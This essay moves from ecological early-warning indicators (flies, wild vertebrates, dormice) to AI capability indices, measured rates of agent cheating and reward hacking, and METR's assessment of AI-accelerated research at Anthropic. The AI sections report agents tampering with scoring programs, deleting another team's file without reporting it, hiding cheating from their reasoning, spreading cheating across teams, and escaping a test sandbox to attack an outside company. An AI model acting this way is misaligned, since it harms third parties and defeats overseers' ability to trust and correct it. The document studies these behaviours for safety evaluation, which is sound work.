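Burant, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Early warning indicators of population collapse in a seasonal environment*, measured individual fruit flies (*Drosophila melanogaster*), whereas the lake and beehive studies did not measure individual animals. The flies alternated between a breeding season and a non-breeding season, which is closer to nature than a constant microcosm. The researchers removed 10% or 20% of the habitat per generation, in the breeding season for some populations and in the non-breeding season for others. They counted the flies at the start of each season, and measured body mass and activity in a sample at the end of each generation.

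When the flies lost breeding habitat, the declining populations produced signals like those in earlier experiments, and adding traits generally improved detection of a coming collapse. The signals were weaker when the flies lost non-breeding habitat. The abstract reports this improvement for traits as a group, so it supports combining traits with counts but doesn't show whether body mass or activity was responsible. It also gives no true- or false-positive rates to compare with those from the *Didinium* tubes.

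Traits could help here partly because the records are short. At the faster rate of loss, half of the habitat is gone in about three generations. At the slower rate, this takes five to seven generations, depending on whether each loss is a share of the original habitat or of what remains. Two counts per generation therefore give roughly six to 14 counts for detecting slowing down, far fewer than the usual minimum of 30 to 50. Measuring average body mass takes only one sample.

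The difference between the seasons is harder to attribute to the data, because the species, measurements and rates of loss were the same. Burant and colleagues think the difference depends on how well the population can rebound in the following season. In an invented example, N flies survive the non-breeding season and leave 10N/(1 + 0.005N) offspring, so crowding limits reproduction. If 200 survive, they leave 1,000 offspring. If habitat loss halves the survivors to 100, they leave 667, so the next count falls by only a third.

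Less crowding could keep the stress from showing up in body size too. With fewer parents, each young fly may have as much food as before, or more, and grow to a normal size even though the population is declining every winter. The same thing may have happened to the *Paramecium* that lived with flatworms. This experiment therefore supports the third explanation, an unresponsive trait, though the same trait can respond to habitat loss in one season and much less in another.

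Seasons can also cause false alarms. *A fitness trade-off between seasons causes multigenerational cycles in phenotype* reports an experiment in which fruit flies lived through 58 generations of repeated seasonal changes in resources. Selection favoured different body sizes in different seasons, and together with crowding this made both body size and population size rise and fall in regular cycles lasting several generations. An observer who saw only the downward half of a cycle could easily mistake it for the start of a collapse.

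A record covering several cycles would partly solve this problem, because a smooth, regular cycle never departs from its own average by more than 1.41 standard deviations. A 1σ alarm would still go off in every cycle, but a 2σ alarm would never go off. Adding body size to counts gives little protection against these false alarms, because the same cycle drives both.

### Body size and climate in wild vertebrates

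Clements and Ozgul listed climate change, along with hunger and pollution, among the stresses that tend to reduce body size. In *Changes in phenology mediate vertebrate population responses to temperature globally*, Radchuk, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of climate on animals' traits in turn affect population size. They gathered 213 long-term studies of 73 species of wild birds, mammals, reptiles and fish. Of these studies, 116 recorded body mass or dimensions, and 97 recorded phenology, the timing of yearly events such as breeding and migration.

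For each population, they estimated how strongly the trait responded to climate and how strongly the population's growth rate depended on the trait. The effect that climate has on growth through the trait is the product of the two:

effect through the trait = (effect of climate on the trait) × (effect of the trait on growth)

Suppose a warm year lowers average body mass by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of lost mass lowers the growth rate by 0.2. The warm year then lowers the growth rate by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 through body mass. If either number were zero, this effect would also be zero, and body mass would provide no information about how climate affects the population.

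For body mass and dimensions, the first factor was missing. Radchuk and colleagues searched for the part of the year whose weather best matched each trait. Such a search nearly always finds some match, so they also estimated how likely each match was to be spurious. Most of the matches with body measurements were probably spurious. The team concludes that these traits are mostly insensitive to climate, and so can't be the route by which climate affects population growth.

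This is good evidence that a trait can fail as a warning because it doesn't respond to the stress, but it doesn't show that body size is unrelated to population growth. A population whose animals grew thin from lack of food might still be heading for a decline. Radchuk and colleagues also removed the long-term trend from temperature before the analysis, so they tested responses to unusually warm or wet years rather than to decades of warming. They could have missed a gradual decline in size over decades, which is the kind of change a warning index is meant to detect.

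Poor data may also explain part of the result. The median length was 14.5 years for studies of body measurements and 25 years for studies of timing, and Radchuk and colleagues found that apparent links with temperature were more likely to be spurious in shorter studies. About 44% of the body studies measured dimensions such as leg length, which may change more slowly than mass.

Phenology did respond to climate, with breeding and other yearly events coming earlier in warm years. In 59% of studies, climate's effect on population growth through this change in timing was neutral or positive. This is a different way for a trait to mislead, because an observer could take earlier breeding as a sign of stress when it may be the adjustment that keeps the population growing.

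### Lighter dormice

The garden dormouse has disappeared from more than half of its former range. Erhardt, Förschler and Fietz (2025), in *Reduced Body Mass in a Highly Insectivorous Mammal, the Garden Dormouse*, studied a Black Forest population that they describe as "presumably thriving and stable". They compared animals caught in 2018–2021 with animals caught in 2003–2005. Allowing for body size, adults in the later period weighed about 12% less in September, just before hibernation. Females averaged 75.5 grams instead of 85.5, and males 91.8 instead of 105.1, though there were only four September measurements of males in each period. Young dormice also gained weight more slowly, and births peaked once a year instead of twice.

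Erhardt and colleagues call these changes early warning signals and suspect that the decline of insects caused them. The mechanism is plausible, because dormice live on stored fat all winter. At the rate males lost weight during hibernation in the earlier period, a male with ten grams less fat would run out 54 days sooner, in March, when food is scarce. Yet the average date of births, which closely follows the end of hibernation, had not changed, and the dormice weighed about the same in May as in the earlier period.

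Erhardt and colleagues suggest that the normal weights in May could mean that only the heaviest dormice survived the winter. If so, the deaths of the lightest animals could raise average body mass and hide a problem. A monitoring scheme that weighed the dormice only in spring would have missed the clear change in their weight in autumn. Alternatively, dormice with less fat may save energy by waking less often during hibernation, in which case low weight in September would be less dangerous than it looks.

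It isn't known whether the lighter dormice are heading for a decline. At the main site, the researchers caught 67 individuals in three years of the first period and 84 in four years of the second, or about 22 and 21 a year. They checked the nest boxes more often in two of the earlier years, so there is no sign of a fall in numbers there, although captures are only a rough guide to population size. At a second site, they caught 13 dormice in the first period and none in the second. They then added a third site where dormice were already known to live, so it can't show whether the species is declining across the area.

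The weight loss can't yet count as a true or a false positive. Data from only two periods also can't show whether weights fell steadily over the 15 years or vary from one group of years to the next. Continuing to weigh dormice every September and to count them at all three sites would show whether numbers fall after weight does. Adding sites where insects are still plentiful would provide the comparison that most records of wild animals lack.

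## AI capability scores and behaviour measurements as separate signals

The dormouse researchers weighed the animals and counted how many they caught, and the two records could conflict. Evaluators of AI systems can likewise record both capability and behaviour. A capability score measures what a system can do, such as the share of hard mathematics problems it solves. A behaviour measurement shows what a system tends to do when left to choose, such as how often it cheats. Both matter for safety, because a system acting on its own does serious harm only if it has the skill to cause damage and some tendency to use it. But a second measurement adds little if it mostly repeats the first, as four of the five count-based indicators nearly did in the *Didinium* experiment.

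### A single score can run out or jump

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so this was quick but not exceptional. The next model's score can rise by only 2.4 points, even if the model is far more capable, so an observer who watched only this score might conclude that progress had stalled.

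A score also depends on how the evaluator runs the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Both are correct, but they come from running the same model with different software. An evaluator who switched from the standard setup to the adapted one partway through a series of scores would record a jump of about 30 points with no change in the model. Whaling catches were similarly unreliable, because better ships could raise the catch even if the number of whales had not grown.

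### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models over periods longer than a single benchmark stays useful, and now calculates it from 41 benchmarks. The index can compare two models with no benchmark in common if each shares one with a third model.

The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

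μ = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes with capability around that point. Epoch AI's example uses two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% and one with an ECI of 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same models should score 25% and 72%.

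Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power. A Bayesian model gives a range of plausible values for each. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An AI model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information.

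How little they reveal follows from the equations. A one-point rise in C changes the expected score by about αμ(1 − μ). Epoch AI assumes that the random scatter around that score has a standard deviation of 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), where σ is the benchmark's own noise level. Squaring the ratio of the two gives a rough measure of what the benchmark reveals about C:

information = α²μ(1 − μ)/(4σ²)

By this calculation, a benchmark on which a model scores 97.6% provides 9% as much information about that model as it would if the model scored 50%. At a score of 5%, it provides 19% as much. The *Didinium* index weighted every indicator equally, whereas this one gives a benchmark less weight as scores approach the maximum.

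The index does not remove the setup problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025) built the original version from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some of the scores came from outside sources that generally ran different models with different software. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model. Claude models, for example, did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse on one that required interpreting images.

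Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI now has its own version of the index, which appears in its safety report for GPT-6.2. Any such index tracks general capability better than a single saturating test does, but it combines only capability scores.

### What another benchmark adds

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between categories. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks on a leaderboard from July 2026. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The last two results are not fully independent, because both use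 data from the leaderboard company Artificial Analysis.

In the earlier formula for adding indicators, correlation between their errors limited what each new one could contribute. Here much of the correlation is signal, because the benchmarks measure the same thing. Suppose each benchmark measures one general capability plus its own independent noise, and any two correlate at ρ = 0.79. The average of k benchmarks then captures this share of the variation in general capability:

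kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The share is 79% for one benchmark, 92% for three and 98% for twelve. Adding a few benchmarks therefore makes the estimate of general capability more precise. After that, the main reason to add one is to replace another that has saturated. If a future incident depends on something other than general capability, such benchmarks will not predict it, whether there are twelve or a hundred.

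Including models released years apart inflates these correlations. Such models differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI points out, so two benchmarks can correlate strongly just because scores on both have risen over time. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the dominant factor (R² = 0.505). If date affects scores only through that factor, the mean correlation of 0.79 would be about 0.65 among models released at the same time. That is still high but leaves more room for differences between competing models.

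Some of those differences correlate with which developer made the model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is named after the pattern that remains in the scores once general capability is removed. That pattern could be more interesting as a warning sign than the general capability index, but it still describes what models can do.

### How often models cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a direct measure of behaviour, the share of runs in which each AI agent cheats when an ordinary task gives it the opportunity. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run,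 an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
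| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be noise, but those between neighbours could be noise. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, which can hide a problem concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others would average 4%, and one that cheated in a fifth of those runs would average 0.8%.

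Behaviour measurements depend on the setup too. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 leading models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The wording of the instructions can matter as much. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more when told not to.

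Cheating is also only one kind of behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates, but Google's newest Gemini models were, according to Faisal, among the strongest in Gray Swan's tests of resistance to hidden malicious instructions. If safety measurements disagree more than capability benchmarks do, a new safety measurement should add more information than a new capability benchmark. One reversed ranking is only weak evidence that they do, and resisting an attacker may depend partly on skill.

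### Does cheating follow capability?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for a link between capability and cheating in its cybersecurity tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend by capability. AISI concludes that the details of training substantially shape this behaviour. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

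These five models are weak evidence that cheating and capability are unrelated. With only five data points, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a fairly strong relationship could go undetected. The models also came from only two developers.

Gray Swan's results hint that more capable models cheat less. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers may have trained their newer models to behave better, but a more capable model also has less need to cheat because it can complete more of the tasks honestly.

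There is some evidence for the second explanation. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. The paper suggests that safety training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, a low cheating rate on ordinary tasks partly measures capability, and it could rise when people give the model harder work.

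An evaluator could separate the explanations by matching task difficulty to the model, for instance by using tasks that each model solves honestly about half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related test of whether the model declines a planted shortcut on difficult problems.

The two measurements can also share errors, as the counts and lengths in whaling logbooks did. In Kouremetis's study, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average under the basic instructions, but only 26.1% without cheating. If an evaluator detected and removed only half of the cheated passes, the capability score would be 33.8%, which is too high, and the number of cheated passes recorded would be half the true figure. Undetected cheating therefore makes a model look both more capable and more honest than it is.

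Asking the model does not solve this, because AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating and often left it out of their written reasoning too. AISI's figures come from an automated monitor, and it treats them as a lower bound. Where possible, the behaviour measurement should use evidence that the model cannot edit, such as network logs, for the same reason that surveys of living whales were a better check on the logbooks than oil production.

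### Warning sign or harm

Cawley (2026) argues for treating cheating as a precursor in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The idea resembles the proposed timeline of population collapse, in which behaviour changes first and numbers fall last. It has some experimental support. According to Faisal, Anthropic research from August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

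Cheating also spread to new tasks in Vaid's (2026) *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. This supports the view that cheating on one task can predict cheating on another, though the new problems were not necessarily more dangerous.

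Vaid's results also show that testing one agent can be a poor way to predict what a group will do. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing cheating accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that tested its agents one at a time and then deployed them in teams could be falsely reassured.

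Cheating on a test is sometimes harmful in itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's scoring program. AISI had a near miss when it accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation system, and set off a security alert.

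The available incident records cannot show how often minor cheating leads to serious harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, of which an automated classifier rated 121 (3.4%) as severe. The reports are unverified, and they leave out runs in which an agent behaved well, so they cannot establish how often agents misbehave. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the evaluation organisation METR, includes 25 incidents that combined overreach with deception. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

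This suggests separating cheating rates on simulated tasks from those on real tasks. Cheating on a simulated task is a possible early warning whose reliability still needs testing, while cheating on a real task is one of the outcomes a warning should predict. Counting the same incident as both a warning and an outcome would make any warning look more reliable than it is.

### Adding or multiplying

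In the *Didinium* index, mean size and the coefficient of variation were both signs of the same approaching collapse, so adding them reduced the noise. Capability and cheating are more like two factors in a product:

expected harm = number of tasks × cheating rate × average damage per cheat

Suppose one model cheats in 50% of tasks and does £1 of damage each time, while a more capable model cheats in 1% of tasks and does £100 of damage each time. The expected harm per task is £0.50 for the first and £1 for the second. Models could therefore become more dangerous even as their cheating rate fell. AISI makes the related point that the consequences of cheating could grow with capability even if the rate stayed the same.

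A standardized sum can give very different models the same index. A model two standard deviations above average in capability and two below average in cheating has an index of zero, the same as a model that is average in both. Taking logarithms first would turn the product of cheating rate and damage into a sum, since log(rate × damage) = log(rate) + log(damage), but a capability score doesn't measure damage. A developer would still have to estimate how much more harm a cheating model could do with each rise in the score, and that depends on the access people give it.

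The total amount of cheating also depends on how many tasks a model performs. A model that cheats at a rate of 0.8% would cheat 8,000 times in a million tasks, more than the 6,280 times that a model with a rate of 62.8% would cheat in 10,000 tasks. Neither rate should carry over directly to ordinary work, because Gray Swan's scenarios are designed to offer a chance to cheat.

### Tests on held-out data

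Two studies test combinations of AI scores on data not used to fit them. In one, Ho and colleagues used the original capability index to predict a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to complete the longest tasks the model can usually manage. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

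FrontierMath, the best single score, did better than the index. It explained 97%, but only about ten models had results for both FrontierMath and the time horizon. If Ho and colleagues split those models in the same way, they had about four for the test. Five other benchmarks also did better than the index, each with 13 models or fewer. A fair comparison would use the same models for every predictor.

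Zhu held out benchmarks instead of models, using 96 model versions with complete results to predict each of four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, from the other 11 benchmarks. Three factors predicted the held-out scores better than one general factor, reducing the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Because the scores were standardized, this is less than 4% of their variance. The advantage appeared with linear methods, which fitted best, and reversed with methods based on decision trees. Several capability factors may therefore contain slightly more information than one, as one would expect from the high correlations.

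Neither of these held-out tests predicts a later capability or incident from earlier data, and neither includes a behaviour measurement. Ho and colleagues extrapolate the trend in their index to October 2028, but nobody can check that forecast yet. The two tests support combining benchmarks to estimate capability, but they don't show whether adding a cheating rate would improve a warning. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes a closer test, in which OpenAI forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. Comparing such forecasts, made with and without a capability score, against later behaviour would test the combination directly.

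A test that counted each model once would have little power. Gray Swan has cheating rates for 20 models. If five of them later caused a serious incident, the area under the ROC curve for a predictor with no skill would have a standard deviation of 0.15. A combined index with an area of 0.80 would be barely distinguishable from chance, and nobody could tell it apart from a single score with an area of 0.75. Models from the same developer also resemble each other, so 20 models provide less evidence than 20 independent cases would. Developers could get much more data by scoring individual deployments, provided they settled on the index beforehand and kept records of the deployments in which nothing went wrong.

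## The November 2026 assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic

METR studied only one company when it asked whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, whereas Gray Swan could compare 20 models. The question matters because a company whose models help to build their successors may have less and less time to find the faults in each one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff based this figure on their judgment of several kinds of evidence rather than on a formula, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

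### The evidence

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that it neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. METR therefore depended on Anthropic's records and employees for nearly all of its evidence.

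| Evidence | What METR found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark index | Scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before | Result depends on the analysis, and the benchmarks are saturating |
| Training compute | Faster growth in computing power does not explain the change | Rules out one cause without establishing another |
| Interviews | AI lets researchers try more ideas | About 15 people, and no consensus among staff on AI's share |
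| Staff polls | Employees felt about 12 times faster at their own work | Informal votes about personal speed |
| Redacted measures | Not public | Outsiders can't check them |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's main analysis gave the figure of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave a wider range of estimates, from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

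A single jump can also look like a faster pace. Suppose an index normally rises 10 points a year. If it jumps 10 points in one day and otherwise keeps its old pace, it gains 20 points that year, the same as if its pace had doubled. The two cases differ clearly only in the following year, when the index gains 10 points if it had jumped and 20 if its pace had doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change. Scores for newer unreleased models make that explanation harder to defend. They also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, a correction nobody outside the company could have made.

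The estimate also depends on the comparison period. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If Anthropic's normal pace was a third higher than its measured pace in the comparison period, the estimate of 1.9 would also fall to about 1.4.

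METR was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration, but factors other than AI could still have contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. That is close to 2^0.8, or 1.74, which is AI's share of a twofold overall speed-up if separate speed-ups multiply. METR also said it would not be surprised by an overall figure of 1.3 or 3, for which the same calculation gives an AI contribution of 1.2 or 2.4.

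### Twelve times faster at work

METR treated the staff polls as very loose evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already faulted the company for relying on a staff survey with a small sample, poor framing and too few answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR asked for other evidence that could be more of a leading indicator.

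A factor of 12 for individuals and a factor of 2 for the company can both be right. Let s be the share of past progress that came from better software and methods, with the rest coming from more computing power. If software now improves m times as fast and computing power grows as before, then

overall speed-up = s·m + (1 − s)

With s at one half, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If computing power and labour matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times as much labour. With s at two thirds, doubling the overall pace takes only 6.25 times as much.

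Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses similar reasoning to reach a range of four to nine. Cotra then raises this to about ten, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, and notes that this is close to the 12 from the polls. The agreement is reassuring but weak, because nobody measured the 12 and the result depends heavily on s and on the square root.

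Other measures of productivity give smaller figures. Participants in a survey of AI use by METR (2026) reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that each line was as useful as before. Others at METR disagreed. If AI writes longer code for the same job, the number of lines rises with no gain in research.

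The published evidence apart from the index does little to narrow the estimate. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the index's interval. The other evidence was more useful for judging what caused the acceleration, which no benchmark score can show.

### What readers cannot check

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) had already explained that the company would give evaluators deep access to information it could not publish and have them share their reasoned conclusions. METR kept control of those conclusions and could disclose where a redaction mattered. It listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

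Some of the most important findings depend on this material. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A reader can't tell whether METR found good evidence that no bottleneck existed or just found no evidence of one.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team was not unanimous. The hidden evidence could have persuaded most of the team without being decisive.

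Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These disclosures make METR's judgement easier to trust, but they don't replace the data.

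### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. By Cotra's paraphrase of the July 2026 version, it has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. AI is a plausible cause of the change, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

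The policy therefore uses the two simple rules for combining alarms, a "both" rule for its two conditions and an "either" rule in the phrase "observes or expects."

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

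The criticism is fair, because 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold and the evidence is too imprecise for that difference to be meaningful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had stated in the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner considers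 the two statements compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

Anthropic and METR still disagree about METR's estimate that progress had already about doubled. Anthropic concedes the threshold but not that estimate. Relying on expectations is sensible for an early warning, because a company that waits for confirmation loses time. But METR could not describe some of the material, including forecasts, so outsiders cannot check the expectation or how much it had changed since August.

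The delay may have been harmful. If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic took 118 days to say so. At twice the former pace, research would have progressed as much in that time as it used to in nearly eight months.

### What one score would have concluded

An alarm set to go off when a single estimate reached 2 would mostly have stayed silent. The table also shows a threshold of 1.5, chosen here to illustrate a safety margin.

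| Estimate of the speed-up | Value | Reaches 2 | Reaches 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | No | No |
| Index, models from all developers | 1.4 | No | No |
| Index, before the newest unreleased models | 1.7 | No | Yes |
| Index, METR's main analysis | 1.9 | No | Yes |
| Leading indicator from the August report | 1.97 | No | Yes |
| Index, highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | Yes | Yes |

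The estimate was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so "no" is a poor summary of it. If the interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure exceeds 2. A rule that goes off when the best estimate reaches 2 would not have gone off, but one that goes off when Anthropic cannot rule out 2 would have.

The index also differs slightly from the measure in the policy. METR compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained pace before AI contributed much. If that pace was 20% above METR's average, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.6. The policy also covers overall capabilities, whereas the benchmarks measure well-specified tasks. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, nevertheless reads its findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed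 the threshold. That reading is reasonable, but it depends on judgements about the baseline and the cause of the faster progress, which can't be settled from the index.

### A fixed rule or expert judgement

Risk managers in other industries often write such rules in advance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe a rule that pairs a proxy for the level of risk with a proxy for how well the safeguards work. If the first reaches its threshold, the second must reach a matching threshold, and if it can't, the company pauses development or deployment. They recommend a safety margin because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly.

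Few companies come close to this. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI developers against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used unmeasurable words such as "severe". Phrases such as "may consider" left companies free to decide later what to do. Anthropic's factor of two is more definite, but two people could be sure of reaching the same answer only if the policy named the index, the baseline and the method of analysis.

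The main advantage of a fixed rule is that a company can't reinterpret it after seeing the result. In August, the difference between "less than two" and "roughly two" was a matter of wording, which the company under assessment chose. A precise rule also makes any later weakening visible. This has some legal importance, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

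Expert judgement has an advantage over a fixed rule because the measurements keep changing. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A rule tied to a saturated index would stop giving warnings just as progress sped up. Experts can notice the saturation and use other evidence. They can also investigate what caused a rise, as METR did when it ruled out computing power as the cause.

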